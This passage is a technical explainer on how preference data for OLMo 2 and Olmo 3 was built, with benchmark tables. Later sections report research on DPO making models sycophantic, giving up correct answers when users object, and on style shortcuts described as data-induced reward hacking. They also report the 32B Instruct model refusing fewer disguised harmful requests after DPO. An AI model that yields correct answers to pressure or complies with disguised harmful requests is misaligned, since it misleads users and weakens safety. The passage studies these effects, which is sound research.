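The next recipe, for OLMo 2, kept the general method and used a very mixed pool of models to generate responses. The outside models listed in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) include GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-32B, Falcon 7B, MPT 7B and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, and the pool also included OLMo 2's own SFT checkpoints. A random draw from this pool often contained responses of very different quality.

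### Weak generators return in Olmo 3

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) first replaced the old pool of generators with newer models and the GPT-4o judge with GPT-4.1. The new data did no better than the OLMo 2 data. The researchers suspected that nearly all the generators had become too good, so the chosen and rejected responses no longer differed enough.

They then made the rejected responses worse in two ways. First, they had weaker models write exactly two of the four responses to each prompt. Seven of the 22 named models in the full pool counted as weak, including Qwen3-0.6B, OLMo 2 1B and the older Yi-34B. If models had been drawn at random, about one prompt in five would have had no response from a weak model. Second, they rejected the lowest-scored response instead of a random lower-scored one. If scores follow a bell curve, this widens the average gap between chosen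 and rejected responses from 1.4 to 2.1 standard deviations.

Ettinger and colleagues also used Geng and colleagues' rule without a judge. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The table compares the data sources on an early 7B model. The average covers nine benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH | IFEval | BBH |
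|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
| New pool and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 |
| With weak models in every draw | 56.3 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 50.4 |
| With the worst response rejected too | 57.4 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 | 46.1 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 |
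| Judged and size-ranked pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 |

The two changes to the judged pairs added about one point each, which is the clearest evidence from a published recipe that a strong judge can benefit from weaker generators. But similarity between the new responses doesn't fully explain why the first version of the new data only matched the OLMo 2 data on average. That version doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, so its pairs must have contained a strong signal. Compared with the OLMo 2 data, it improved open-ended chat by 12 points but made the policy worse at following exact instructions and at BBH, and these gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

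A stronger judge didn't help either. Ettinger and colleagues tried GPT-5 in early experiments and found that GPT-4.1 worked better.

The size-ranked pairs were best for math but lowered the IFEval score by almost five points, while the final judged pairs lowered it by only one. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of pairs complement each other, since using both gave the highest average. Most of that advantage comes from BBH, without which the combination leads the size-ranked pairs by 1.0 point instead of 2.8. The BBH result is odd, because the judged pairs alone raised that score by 5.9 points and the size-ranked pairs by 1.8, yet together they raised it by 19.2. A change in how the policy formats its answers could explain part of the jump. The two kinds of pairs probably complement each other, but less than the average suggests.

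For Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out long reasoning before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues used only size-ranked pairs, because too few open models showed their reasoning to make a judged pool practical. At that stage, more SFT on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the policy worse, but the same responses became useful when paired with Qwen3-0.6B's. The researchers filtered the chosen responses by topic and for mentions of other models' identities. They left the rejected ones unfiltered because they thought mistakes there might provide useful contrast. Instruction-following again suffered, with IFEval falling by 2.0 points on the 7B Think model and 1.4 on the 32B. Reinforcement learning then raised both scores well above their starting levels.

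### Length and the later stages of training

In both kinds of pairs, the chosen response tended to be longer. It was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the size-ranked pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, Ettinger and colleagues therefore dropped chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. They did not apply this limit to math, where longer reasoning helps.

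The filter lowered math scores after DPO, but people in informal tests almost always preferred the shorter answers. After reinforcement learning, the model that had started with shorter answers also did better on benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a concise policy fits more reasoning into a fixed token limit, which was 8,000 for the 7B model. Choosing preference data by the scores right after DPO would have favored the longer answers and led to a worse final model.

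More pairs did not always help. With size-ranked data, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME, a math competition, were still rising. Ettinger and colleagues treated the amount of data as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy wrote all eight responses to each prompt, so weak generators had no role. The training system replaced any group whose responses all scored the same. Automatic checkers scored responses to math, code and exact-instruction prompts, and Qwen3-32B, which had written chosen responses for DPO, judged chat responses.

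### What a successful recipe leaves unexplained

At full scale, DPO on this combination raised the 32B Instruct model from 74.4 to 86.6 on MATH and from 42.2 to 69.7 on AlpacaEval 2. The MATH score is slightly above the 84.3 of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off, the setting in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses for the size-ranked pairs. The policy seems to have surpassed the model that wrote those responses through contrast with a weak model, though it may also have learned some of its math from GPT-4.1 and other strong models, whose responses were in the judged pairs.

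The effect of adding one kind of prompt can be hard to predict. When Ettinger and colleagues replaced half of a 100,000-pair mixture with coding prompts, the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 68.5 to 51.7. Removing the instruction-following prompts lowered it to 48.3, which suggests that the coding score depended on more than the coding prompts.

Comparisons between finished datasets don't solve this problem. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained the same two SFT models on each of five open preference datasets, including Tülu 3's and UltraFeedback, but the datasets differ in prompts, generators and judges. To find the cause of a gain, researchers have to change one of these at a time, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they added weak models to the pool and then changed which response to reject.

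### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

A recipe can also change behavior that its benchmarks don't measure, such as *sycophantic agreement*, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in the study answered correctly at first. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proves the answer wrong, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

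Olmo 3 7B Instruct switched 12.5 percent of the time after SFT, 31.6 percent after DPO and 33.0 percent after reinforcement learning. To find the source of the increase after DPO, Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with each kind of pair separately. The rate was 21.1 percent with the judged pairs and 38.1 percent with the size-ranked pairs, according to the full results (the main text gives 35 percent for the size-ranked pairs).

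The training data contained almost no examples of the behavior. Only 4 percent of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, and 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, none of which rewarded the model for giving up a correct answer. A language model judge found agreement with the user's views in about 6 percent of both chosen and rejected responses. When just one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6 percent of the time, so the labels appeared to discourage sycophancy.

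Blank and colleagues base their explanation on how many times more likely the chosen generator is than the rejected one to write a given response, a ratio that also appears in Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO. The policy learns to favor whatever the chosen generator does more often than the rejected one, even if both do it rarely. Qwen3-32B switched answers 13.6 percent of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6 percent, a ratio of more than 20. This would explain why the policy ended up almost three times as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B. The policy trained on bolded sections overshot its data in a similar way.

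To test the idea, they trained policies on 15 pairs of generators and compared each policy's sycophancy with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two generators' sycophancy rates. This log ratio accounted for 76 percent of the variation in sycophancy between policies. The table shows some of the pairs.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen generator's rate | Rejected generator's rate | Policy after DPO |
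|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 3B | 44.9% | 26.3% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 26.3% | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

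The OLMo 2 pairs support the explanation well. The smaller OLMo 2 model is more sycophantic, and choosing its responses made the policy more sycophantic, so size alone can't be the cause. But the last two rows contradict the formula. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring the 14B model's responses nearly doubled the policy's rate from 12.5 percent, and preferring the 4B model's responses cut it by about half. The Llama results are also in the wrong order. The generators' own rates therefore matter, but so does something else. It may be a broader habit of larger models, such as greater willingness to do what the user asks, since several of the challenges order the model to correct itself.

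The ratio of probabilities describes responses to the training prompts, which hardly ever include a user's objection. The explanation therefore also assumes that ordinary responses carry some trace of sycophancy, and that the policy generalises from that trace to a new situation. The experiments are good evidence that this happens, but they don't identify the trace.

### Testing the cause and possible remedies

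Six other methods that learn from chosen and rejected responses produced sycophancy rates between 32 and 45 percent, so the effect does not require DPO. SFT on the chosen responses alone gave a rate of 21.3 percent, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Much of the effect therefore comes from the contrast with the rejected responses.

A second starting model gave a similar result. Tülu 3 8B became less sycophantic during its original DPO stage, from 11.4 to 7.0 percent. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the judged responses with pairs that preferred Qwen3-32B's response over Qwen3-0.6B's, the rate rose to 27.0 percent. The prompts were the same, so they can't explain the increase. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because the original responses also came from a larger pool of models that included the policy.

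Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by removing the worst pairs, which they found by comparing the difference between the two responses, as the model represents it internally, with the change that DPO causes. Dropping as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect, although in earlier work the same method had reduced another unwanted behavior by 63 percent by dropping 30,000. With random subsets of the size-ranked pairs, the sycophancy rate was 17.9 percent for 20,000 pairs and 31.1 percent for 75,000, about the same as after Olmo 3's full DPO stage. Nearly every pair may therefore contribute a little, in which case no filter can remove the problem without removing much of the data. Using fewer pairs reduces sycophancy but also gives up some of the benefit of DPO, since Olmo 3's chat scores kept improving up to at least 75,000 pairs.

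Blank and colleagues propose using chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, most practically by having a judge select from a large pool. The judged half of Olmo 3's data only partly supports this, because training on it still raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5 to 21.1 percent. One reason may be that weak models had to be included. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so a rule that widens the quality gap can also widen the sycophancy gap. Matching generators by their measured rates isn't reliable either, as the Qwen3 14B and 4B pair shows. A trial run is a better check, because training on 20,000 pairs raised the rate by more than five points, well beyond the margin of error. A developer could therefore have noticed the problem before generating the rest of the data.

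The results cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of test. The increase also depends on how the user objects. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, the Olmo 3 policy gave in 97.5 percent of the time before DPO and 96.7 percent after, but DPO made it give in more often to vaguer objections.

### Safety training with several generators

Style shortcuts are a particular concern in safety training, where a policy has to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. *More is Less* (2025), which studies the pitfalls of using preference data from several models in safety training, describes such shortcuts as reward hacking caused by the data. If the chosen refusals all come from a model that opens with an apology, and the rejected responses come from one that never does, the policy can fit the labels by learning to apologise, and may then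 go on to answer the dangerous question. Having one model write both responses avoids this cue. BeaverTails, an earlier safety dataset, used a single 7B model to write several answers to each question.

Olmo 3's safety scores show how much resistance to attacks can change during DPO. WildJailbreak tests whether a model refuses disguised harmful requests and answers harmless requests that resemble them.

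| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after DPO | Harmless requests answered, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 80.9% → 72.5% | 88.1% → 96.4% |
| Instruct 32B | 83.5% → 51.5% | 86.9% → 99.6% |
| Think 7B | 23.4% → 27.5% | 99.1% → 98.5% |
| Think 32B | 17.6% → 17.5% | 99.2% → 99.6% |

The Instruct models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests. This corrected a tendency to refuse too much, but the 32B model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 points. However, refusals of undisguised harmful requests did not fall. On HarmBench, which consists largely of such requests, the 32B model's score rose from 90.5 to 93.9.

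Qwen3-32B is a plausible source of the drop. Without its reasoning mode, it refused only 25.7 percent of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak. About a tenth of the prompts in the Instruct preference data concerned safety, and the size rule marks Qwen3-32B's response as chosen even when it complies with a harmful request and Qwen3-0.6B refuses. The Think models also trained on Qwen3-32B's responses and did not become less safe, but they already refused few of these requests, so their refusal rate had much less room to fall.

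The judged pairs could also have contributed, since GPT-4.1 scored responses for qualities such as helpfulness but did not score safety separately. Training the 32B model on each kind of pair separately, as Blank and colleagues did with the 7B model for sycophancy, would show which kind weakened its resistance to disguised requests.
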